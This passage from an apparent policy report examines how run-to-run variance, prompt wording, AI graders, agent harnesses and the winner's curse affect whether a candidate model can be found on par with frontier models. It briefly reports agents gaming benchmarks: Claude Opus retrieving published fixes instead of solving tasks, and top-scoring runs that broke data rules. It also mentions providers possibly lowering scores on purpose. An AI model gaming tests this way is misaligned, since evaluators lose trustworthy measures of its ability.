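Miller's figures for B and W are hypothetical. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured B and W in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), using 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose automatic judge decided whether each program was correct. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two versions of the prompt, for a total of 15,840 attempts.

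Their main result is that repeating the test can divide the variance of a single-run score by at most 1 + W/B, the factor for infinitely many runs. In Miller's example this factor is 3. For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the median was 1.34 and the range 1.05 to 1.71. Since the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and that of the most variable model by 23%. The factor is low because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times.

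The same consistency explains why an interval that pools all the runs is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Five attempts at one problem mostly repeat the same information, so 99 problems with five runs each do not give 495 independent results. For the fixed set, pooling wrongly counts differences in difficulty between the problems as random error.

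Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models and compared each with its neighbour on the same problems. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, five runs were not enough to establish, at the 95% level, which model was better. These 12 included both comparisons among the top three models. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, were almost indistinguishable, with a 57% probability that the higher-ranked one was really better.

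If a new question costs c times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per question is √(c × W/B), where W is the variance between runs on the same question and B is the variance between questions. On this benchmark, the optimum rises above one run once a question costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and reaches five runs at about 88 times. Two or three runs per question are useful whatever the relative cost, because one run is not enough to estimate W and B separately.

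The ceiling of 1.34 does not apply to other tests. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which leaves less randomness than the settings of 0.6 to 1.0 common in this kind of work, and each model wrote its program in a single step. Agents' scores vary more between runs. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview, run with one of the agent programs, solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. That implies a W of 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, which is about half of the total variance of 0.23. The ceiling here is therefore around 2, although this is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs.

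### Repetition when two models are compared

Repetition is more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so a paired comparison cancels much of the between-question variance. It does not cancel the within-question variance, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's. If two models both have Zhou and colleagues' median ratio of W to B, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, pairing raises the ceiling from 1.34 to 2.7.

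Wang measured this split for many pairs of models and found that the within-question part is typically larger in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of that from run-to-run variation, so run-to-run variation accounted for at least 80% of the variance. That share was even higher when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model.

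The question-by-question differences between the candidate, with 355 correct answers, and the reference model, with 365, have a variance of 0.20, so one run of 500 questions reliably detects only gaps of 5.6 points or more. If 80% of that variance comes from the runs, ten runs per model reduce it to 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056, and the detectable gap falls to 3.0 points. Unlimited runs would lower it to 2.5 points, which is still larger than the two-point gap between these models.

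The answer changes if only these 500 questions matter, as they do if "recorded" refers to the score. The 0.04 then drops out of the calculation, and ten runs are enough to detect a gap of 1.6 points. The same ten runs could therefore establish that the candidate does worse on this benchmark, but not that it is less able.

Testers sometimes confuse these two conclusions. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, requires at least five trials per task. That is good practice, but Wang objects that the published Terminal-Bench paper calculates its confidence intervals only from the variation between runs. Such intervals leave out the error from having fewer than 100 tasks. Wang also points out that, with enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if it is consistent. Testers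 therefore still have to decide whether a significant difference is large enough to matter.

### Why temperature zero is not a remedy

A model's answers can vary between runs even when the temperature is set to 0 to get one definite score. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding agent attempted 980 web development tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of the results (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature 0, and for some agents the variation was greater than at the usual setting.

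Many providers no longer let users set the temperature to 0. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had seven commercial models, each accessed through two services, judge whether documents about medical devices met specified requirements. Of these 14 combinations, eight rejected a temperature of 0 and four accepted the value but ignored it. Google Cloud's documentation for one of the models, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, confirms that the service ignores custom temperatures. Over two days of identical requests, 12 of the 14 combinations changed at least one verdict, for instance from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". One model gave the same verdicts in all five runs on each day but changed one or two of its 70 verdicts between the two days, so five runs on a single day would have missed the change.

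Even where temperature 0 makes a model's answers repeatable, it can make the measurement worse. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a true-or-false test, the model at temperature 0 always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. W, the run-to-run variance, falls from 1/6 to zero, but B, the variance between questions, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of understanding program code. Run-to-run variation accounted for most of the variance at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of questions accounted for most of it at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

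The temperature setting can also change the quality of the answers. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about 64% at both its recommended temperature and 0. A provider that wants to stay below the frontier could therefore get a much lower score for some models by testing at temperature 0.

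Whoever controls the servers can eliminate the numerical differences, but this slows processing. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the first deterministic version took about twice as long as ordinary processing, and an improved one took about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to 34%, and in Suzuki's tests it was 18%. A newer method, *CoRun* (2026), processes 15% to 324% more than the earlier deterministic approach in the same time.

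Exact reproducibility would be valuable in a legal dispute because the provider and the AI Office could rerun a test and get the same answers. But a reproducible run is only one of many possible runs, and its score can be arbitrary. Yuan and colleagues found that at temperature 0, changing the number of processors can change the score. The LMSYS software offers a better option than temperature 0 because it can reproduce random picks exactly from a stored seed. A tester can then run a model ten times at its normal temperature with ten different seeds, average the results, and let others check every run.

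### The best run and the average run

A tester can turn several runs into a score in more than one way. The mean estimates how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. Another common measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of solving the question under pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves a question one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed, which has probability p^k.

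The choice of how to combine repeated attempts into one score can matter more than any of the random errors. DeepSWE-preview scores 34.4% on average, 52.9% if one success in five attempts is enough, and 15.5% if all five must succeed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares the best of four attempts with the mean of four for 76 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The best was higher in every case, as expected, and by 19.4 points in one case.

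Single-attempt accuracy and pass@k are both valid measures, but they can rank models in opposite orders. Wang compares a model that solves every question 10% of the time with one that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if the user can recognize a correct answer and try as often as necessary, the first model eventually solves everything and the second still solves only half. Repeated attempts are realistic for some of the risks behind the AI Act. For example, someone looking for a software vulnerability can try many times and needs only one success. This is a reason to use pass@k in a parity finding, provided that both models get the same number of attempts. Single-attempt accuracy is the better measure where mistakes are serious or hard to notice.

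Publishing the highest total from several complete runs is harder to defend. Unlike pass@k, this total does not correspond to anything a user could obtain, because nobody knows in advance which run will score highest. The expected maximum also rises with the number of runs, even though the model stays the same. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs averages 2.3 points above the mean. Equal maximums can also hide real differences. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run of an expense reimbursement task, but Qwen's other runs did not reproduce that result.

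Taking the highest score also tends to select runs in which something went wrong with the test. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identical runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on how to use the data. Among the remaining runs, picking the best of three reliably produced a better program. But when they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

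When people dispute whether a candidate model matches a reference model, the two scores may come from different procedures. If the reference model's 73% was the best of ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its average was probably about 70.7%. A candidate that averages 71% would then appear two points behind, even though the two models perform equally well.

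## Prompt wording, grading and test software as sources of error

Ten runs of the same test share one prompt wording, one grader and one computer setup. If the wording suits the reference model better than the candidate, it does so in all ten runs, so averaging them does not reduce the error. Testers can detect this error, like other systematic errors, only by changing how they run the test.

### Wording and format

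Prompt sensitivity means that a score changes when a tester rewords or reformats the questions without changing what they ask. Early studies found large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) changed only formatting, such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation between parts of the prompt, and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) paraphrased the instructions of existing benchmarks and found that some paraphrases reversed the ranking of models.

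A model's bias toward certain answer letters can also skew its score on multiple-choice tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. The model chose C 32% of the time and D only 20%. A model with this bias scores higher when the answer key contains many Cs. Asking each question four times, with the options rotated through the letters, cancels the bias but takes four times as many queries.

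Prompt wording usually changes models' scores more than their ranking. Didenko and colleagues also describe PromptEval, a method that estimates how a model would score under many prompt templates. Across 100 templates for MMLU, the best and worst scores in a single subject differed by about 10% on average, but the ranking of models over all subjects hardly changed. This is more reassuring when comparing models far apart in the ranking than when comparing two models separated by two points.

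Some of the sensitivity to wording found in early studies probably came from crude grading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested three models on 200 MMLU questions in several wordings. Across four of the wordings, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the score, against about 80% for the choice of questions. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many cut-off replies. If those replies had been counted as wrong, that one prompt would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

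The test covered only one multiple-choice benchmark, which the models found fairly easy, so it doesn't show that current models are insensitive to wording in general. Messing also cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who found that changes to the input that preserve its meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance. A regulator can't assume that wording is harmless on a particular benchmark until someone measures its effect there.

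### Averaging over several wordings

A regulator could prescribe one official prompt wording, but an equally good wording might change the result of the comparison. Alternatively, the tester can treat wordings, like questions, as a sample from all those they could reasonably have used. The tester writes several wordings, puts every question to both models in each one, and averages the results.

With n questions, V wordings and K runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is approximately

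P/V + B/n + Q/(n × V) + W/(n × V × K).

B and W are the between-question and within-question variances from the discussion of repeated runs. P is the variance of the average score across wordings, and Q accounts for wordings that suit some questions better than others. P is the only term here not divided by n, so adding questions does not reduce it. Messing's full formula also has terms for temperature and AI graders.

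Scores under the four MMLU wordings span 1.4 points, which suggests a standard deviation between wordings of roughly 0.7 points. Leaving this variation out understates the standard error by a larger proportion on larger tests. On a 500-question test, including it raises the candidate's standard error only from 2.0 to 2.1 points. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the choice of questions contributes only 0.3 points, and including wording more than doubles the total.

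When two models are compared, wording adds error only if the gap between their scores varies from one wording to the next. A wording that makes the test equally harder for both leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose the gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the earlier calculation, which ignored wording, ten runs per model on 500 questions could reliably detect a gap of 3.0 points. With this variation included, ten runs in a single wording can reliably detect only gaps of 5.1 points or more. Spreading the same number of answers over ten wordings, with one run each, lowers this to 3.2 points. New wordings take little effort to write, so a tester who can do ten runs should nearly always vary the wording between them.

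A handful of wordings is enough to average over but not enough to measure P well. If the effects of wordings are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 3.7 times the value estimated from four wordings. With ten wordings, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times. A regulator could narrow the range by pooling results from earlier models.

The wordings must also be interchangeable, or the average will combine results from different tests. Messing requires them to have the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The fifth MMLU wording did not meet this requirement.

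*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives most questions six paraphrases of their own, whereas a benchmark typically wraps every question in one shared template. Lucky and unlucky phrasings can then also cancel across questions, provided the paraphrases have no quirk in common. Kaplan resamples whole questions to allow for clustering within them.

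### Graders

The answer keys and automatic checks that grade most benchmarks can be wrong. OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

Repairing faulty tasks can change a benchmark's scores substantially. Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed 28 tasks from the previous version. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains came on tasks where agents had failed because of unsuitable machine resources, misleading instructions, or software that had changed since the task was written. Snorkel AI compared the two versions for 14 pairings of a model with an agent program. Most pairings improved, and one, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, gained 12.1 points. Because the gains were unequal, the repairs also changed the gaps between models.

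No program can judge whether an essay is persuasive or a refusal adequate, so testers often have another AI model grade such answers. Messing measured the error from this choice on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered 36 prompts, which gave 141 usable answers. Three AI graders then judged whether each answer was safe, using five wordings of the grading instructions and repeating each judgment eight times. Since every grader saw every answer under every wording, Messing could divide the variance of the average rating among its sources:

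| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some graders are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| The selection of answers within each hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Graders respond differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

The three sources that involve graders contributed 73% in total. Repeating the same judgment contributed less than 0.5%. The disagreement was mostly over a few borderline cases, since 94% of the ratings were "safe".

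Researchers commonly use one grader and one wording and calculate the standard error from the spread of the ratings. On this benchmark and in a second test, on political ideology, that standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included all the sources of error. A correct interval would therefore be two to three times as wide as the usual one. Kaplan quotes 40% to 60% for the same work, probably from an earlier version.

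Using three graders, each with three wordings, roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost of a single judgment per answer. The complete design cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

These figures depend on what the score is supposed to represent. Messing's interval allows for graders that the tester could have used but didn't. If a regulator cares only about the verdict of a fixed panel it appoints, the interval is too wide. In simulations, it contained the panel's value 99% to 100% of the time. Three graders are also very few for estimating how much graders differ in general.

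Messing also took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, and had three AI graders score them under five wordings of the instructions. The aim was to estimate the average score over all 15 combinations of grader and wording. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination were reasonably accurate. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the score from one grader and one wording.

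A developer can exploit this variation by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Messing calculates that if one grader with one wording decides the same matches, the best of 27 equally good versions gains 56 points on the website's Elo rating scale. Averaging over three graders and five wordings reduces the gain to 32 points. It would equally limit how far a developer could lower its score by submitting the worst result.

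In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the tested models' own varying answers and little from the AI grader, so more questions would help more than a better grader. This seems to be the opposite conclusion about graders, but Kaplan compared versions of the same small model before and after further training, so a grader's overall strictness cancelled out.

A parity comparison gets part of this benefit if the same graders judge both models. But a grader's preference for one model's style does not cancel out, and models from different companies differ more in style than two versions of one model. Messing's analysis leaves out this interaction between grader and tested model, so the error that matters most for a parity finding is still unmeasured. Using graders from several developers would at least keep one company's preferences from deciding the result.

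### Agent software and machine limits

An agent works through a harness, the software that passes it the task, gives it tools and controls what it remembers between steps. The choice of harness can change whether one model scores higher than another. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard that Snorkel AI reproduces, Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% with the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 65.6%. Both score 65.8% with Google's harness, Gemini CLI.

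Messing estimated the typical size of this effect from 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. Some harnesses suited particular models better than others did, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap between two models includes this variation from both, so its standard deviation is 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points. The harness alone therefore adds an uncertainty of almost ±10 points to a gap measured with a single harness. Averaging over all six would reduce this to about ±4 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs, do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Once Messing includes the harness and the choice of tasks, the intervals overlap for all 16.

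The computer that runs the agent's programs can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power, with the same harness each time. At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded its specified resources even for a moment, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, only 0.5% of attempts failed for this reason, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

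The score rose partly because fewer attempts crashed and partly because the test in effect became easier. As resources increased to three times the specified amount, infrastructure errors fell but the score barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The extra memory let the agent install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory, so it solved tasks that it could not solve before.

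Giving both models identical machines removes only part of this problem. In one Terminal-Bench task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data science packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed. More generous limits help the models that install packages, so the choice of limit can change the gap between two models even when both run on the same machine.

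The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points on such tests unless the setups are documented and matched. That warning would apply to the two-point gap between the reference model and the candidate if it came from a coding test like this. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model is slower when busy, but they haven't measured this. An outside tester who uses a provider's public service has little control over this variation.

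Benchmark makers can reduce these errors. Terminal-Bench set the resource limits for version 4.0 using Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with ample resources and then choose limits that do not affect the results. Each task now has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely reach. Testers must run the models again when the first digit of the version number changes, but they only need to regrade the stored answers when the second digit changes.

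Missing tasks cause a simpler error. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solves 334 of those 477 scores 70%. Its score on the full test could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

The harness also determines what an agent can look up. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the project's later history and restricted the internet, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two widened from 12 points to 19.

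### A benchmark whose leader depends on the setup

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model must discover the goal and rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it scored 38.3% after the company changed two settings.

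The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's settings, the model kept its reasoning, and the software summarized long histories instead of dropping the oldest moves.

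ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, while with the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every level.

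By November the choice of harness affected which model led. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize data cited in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same harness, a lead of almost nine points. With the adapter, Astra reached 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72% without naming a harness, but a score so far above 79% presumably comes from an adapter as well. If so, Astra leads by about two points when both models use software suited to them, though both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate the models.

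If Fable were the reference model and Astra the candidate, Astra would score well below the frontier with the Standard harness but at or above it with the adapter. More games or more runs would only make each result more precise.

Averaging the two scores does not help either. The mean of 70.3% and 100% is about 85%, which does not describe Astra's performance under either harness. Messing treats harnesses, like prompt wordings, as a sample, which is reasonable when the harnesses are roughly interchangeable. But the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses measure different things. ARC Prize explains that one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it.

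OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that people use in its products, while ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fairer comparison. But the same software can restrict some models more than others. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

For the AI Act, the adapted setup seems the better basis, because systemic risk depends on what people can do with a model, and they will use it with whatever software makes it most capable. Recital 111 also lists the tools a model can access among the grounds for designating it. But the provider knows best which setup suits its model, and a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has no reason to reveal it. The AI Office would have to look for a strong setup itself, and put the same effort into finding one for the reference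 model.

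## Uncertainty about where the frontier lies

The reference model's 73% has so far been a fixed target. In practice, a regulator must decide which model or models represent the frontier and then estimate how good they are. Either step can change the result for a candidate even if its ability stays the same.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose five companies have equally able frontier models, each with a true score of 80% on a test of 198 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the highest of the five will almost always be above 80%. If the errors are independent, the highest score will exceed the true score by an average of 1.16 standard errors, or about 3.3 points. With ten equal models, the average excess would be 4.3 points.

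Now a sixth company submits an equally capable model. Each of the six models is equally likely to score highest, so the candidate gets the top score only about one time in six. If a match meant equalling the highest recorded score, the regulator would usually conclude, wrongly, that the candidate is worse than the other models.

The excess is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because an easy set raises every score and gives the winner no advantage. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 3.3 to 2.3 points, but the sixth model's chance of coming first is still one in six. The excess almost disappears if one model is far ahead, because luck then rarely decides which model comes first.

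Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for public leaderboards. They drew thousands of smaller random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to account for the full benchmark's larger size, which gave an estimate of the bias in the published top score.

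On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated bias in the top score was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. To check their correction for this bias, Xu and colleagues picked the leader on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The error in the top score averaged 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The correction adjusts the top score, whichever model holds it, so it can't identify which models were lucky.

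A regulator can avoid most of the problem by choosing the reference model on one set of questions and measuring it on another, because luck with the first set does not carry over to the second. Rerunning the leader on the same questions is less effective, because it removes only the luck of a good run. Using more questions also helps, and in the example with five equal models, about 2,200 would reduce the expected excess to one point.

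### Four choices of reference

Article 3(64) refers to "the most advanced" models in the plural without giving a number. A regulator could use the best model, a named model, the average of a leading group, or the weakest member of that group as the reference. The table shows how often a candidate would score at least as high as each reference, assuming the five equal models and independent errors from the example.

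| Reference | Equally able candidate passes | Candidate 5 points worse passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the five scores | 17% | under 1% |
| One model, named in advance | 50% | 10% |
| Average of the five | 50% | 5% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 83% | 30% |

Using the highest score as the threshold excludes nearly all weaker models but also most equally able ones. A regulator can instead name one reference model in advance, as the proposed EU capability score does with GPT-4o. This tells providers the target and avoids the winner's curse, provided that the regulator did not choose the model for its score on the same test. But the comparison depends on chance variation in one model's score, and the regulator has to defend the choice and keep it current.

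Averaging five models reduces the reference's standard error from 2.8 to 1.3 points, so fewer weak candidates pass than with a single named model. The drawback is that when the leading models are not equal, some of them fall below the average. If their true scores are 84%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 76%, the average is 80%, and two of the five models used to define the frontier are below it.

Using the weakest member avoids that contradiction, but the lowest of several noisy scores is biased downward by as much as the highest is biased upward. The result also depends on which models are counted in the group, which statistical tests can help decide. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calculates a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the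 total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such ranges to certify which models belong in a top group of a chosen size. A model is included if its worst possible rank falls within that size, excluded if its best possible rank falls outside it, and otherwise left undecided.

If models are grouped only because a test finds no significant differences between them, a worse test produces a larger group. Xu and colleagues use a rule based on overlapping ranges of ranks and place 13 entries in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified. With a shorter benchmark, the tier would include more entries, and the weakest of them would usually be less able. If the weakest member set the standard for being at the frontier, a poor test would lower that standard. A regulator who wants to use the weakest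 member as the standard should therefore fix the size of the group, or the permitted distance from the leader, before seeing the scores.

The same scores can also produce different groups of models, depending on which parts of the test are treated as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini reanalysed the results of 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects with 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The models fell into distinct groups on some subjects, but almost all were equivalent on virology.

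### Testing a candidate against several models

Comparing a candidate with a group of models takes several tests, and each test adds another chance of a false result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally able models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. With the usual 5% threshold for each pair, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but some pairs share a model, so their errors tend to coincide.

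The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it lowered the rate of false findings to 4%. Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects more real differences. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the models were equally able. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. That test and all later ones count as unresolved.

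Chandrahas applied the stricter threshold, Holm's correction, to the nine models' MMLU scores. Of the 36 pairs, the 33 with the largest gaps passed. The smallest remaining p-value then had to be below 5%/3, or 1.7%, but it was about 2.2%, so the procedure stopped. This left three gaps unresolved, all between models adjacent in the ranking. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o at the top, so even with 14,042 questions, the published percentages did not establish which model was best.

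Mandujano Reyes extends paired comparison to any number of models. The method treats each result as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and a random remainder. The analyst first tests whether the models differ at all, then compares pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons. For two models, this gives the same answer as Miller's paired method.

In paired tests of six small open models on the same 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and 3 still did after correction. A closely related analysis gave one of those three a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so two analysts following good practice could have reported different results.

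With five reference models, a dispute over one candidate involves only that candidate's five comparisons, not every pair of models. Whether these comparisons need a correction depends on the claim. A regulator trying to show that the candidate is behind at least one of the five, which must be true if it is behind the best, has five chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction then requires a gap of 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96, and keeping the same statistical power takes about 50% more questions.

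The regulator needs no correction for multiple testing to show that the candidate is behind all five models. If that claim is false, at least one of the five is not really ahead, and the test against that model wrongly shows it ahead at most 5% of the time. But all five tests must be significant, which is hard to achieve when the weakest of the five is only slightly better than the candidate.

### Published scores and new tests

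All these methods work best with question-level results from the same test under comparable conditions. Companies' announcements seldom include question-level results, and paired comparison is impossible without them. Each company also chooses its own prompts, agent software and number of runs. Chandrahas notes that Meta's table does not disclose whether Meta tested the competing models itself or copied their developers' figures. When figures are copied, a statistically significant gap between models can come from differences in how the companies ran the test.

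Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to CAISI (2026), the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier, on DeepSeek's own data. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so faulty scoring is an unlikely explanation. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests, since V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. A provider trying to avoid the AI Act's extra duties would have the opposite incentive from DeepSeek and could report the tests on which its model does badly.

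When one body tests all the models, it can give them the same questions, apply the same grading, keep every answer and choose the number of runs. It still has to decide how far to standardize the setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU and the United States, gives guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends always using the same graders and scoring criteria, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It also suggests using previously reported scores as a check, as CAISI did with GPQA-Diamond.

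Scores from new tests can still differ between evaluators. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to its prompt, agent software and computing limits. CAISI also tested the leading US models with some of their safeguards turned off to reduce refusals, an option the public versions do not offer. An evaluator without similar access could underestimate the frontier.

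### How the US government reports uncertainty

CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and US models are the closest any public body has come to a parity finding, and they have become more explicit about uncertainty. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarized a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. It reported that the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It gave no margin of error, though a gap that large would probably exceed it.

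Three months later, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gave scores to one decimal place, without error bars, and highlighted the top score on each benchmark. On one math test, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. The test has 58 problems, so the gap was less than one problem, and a single run at that level has a standard error of more than 3 points.

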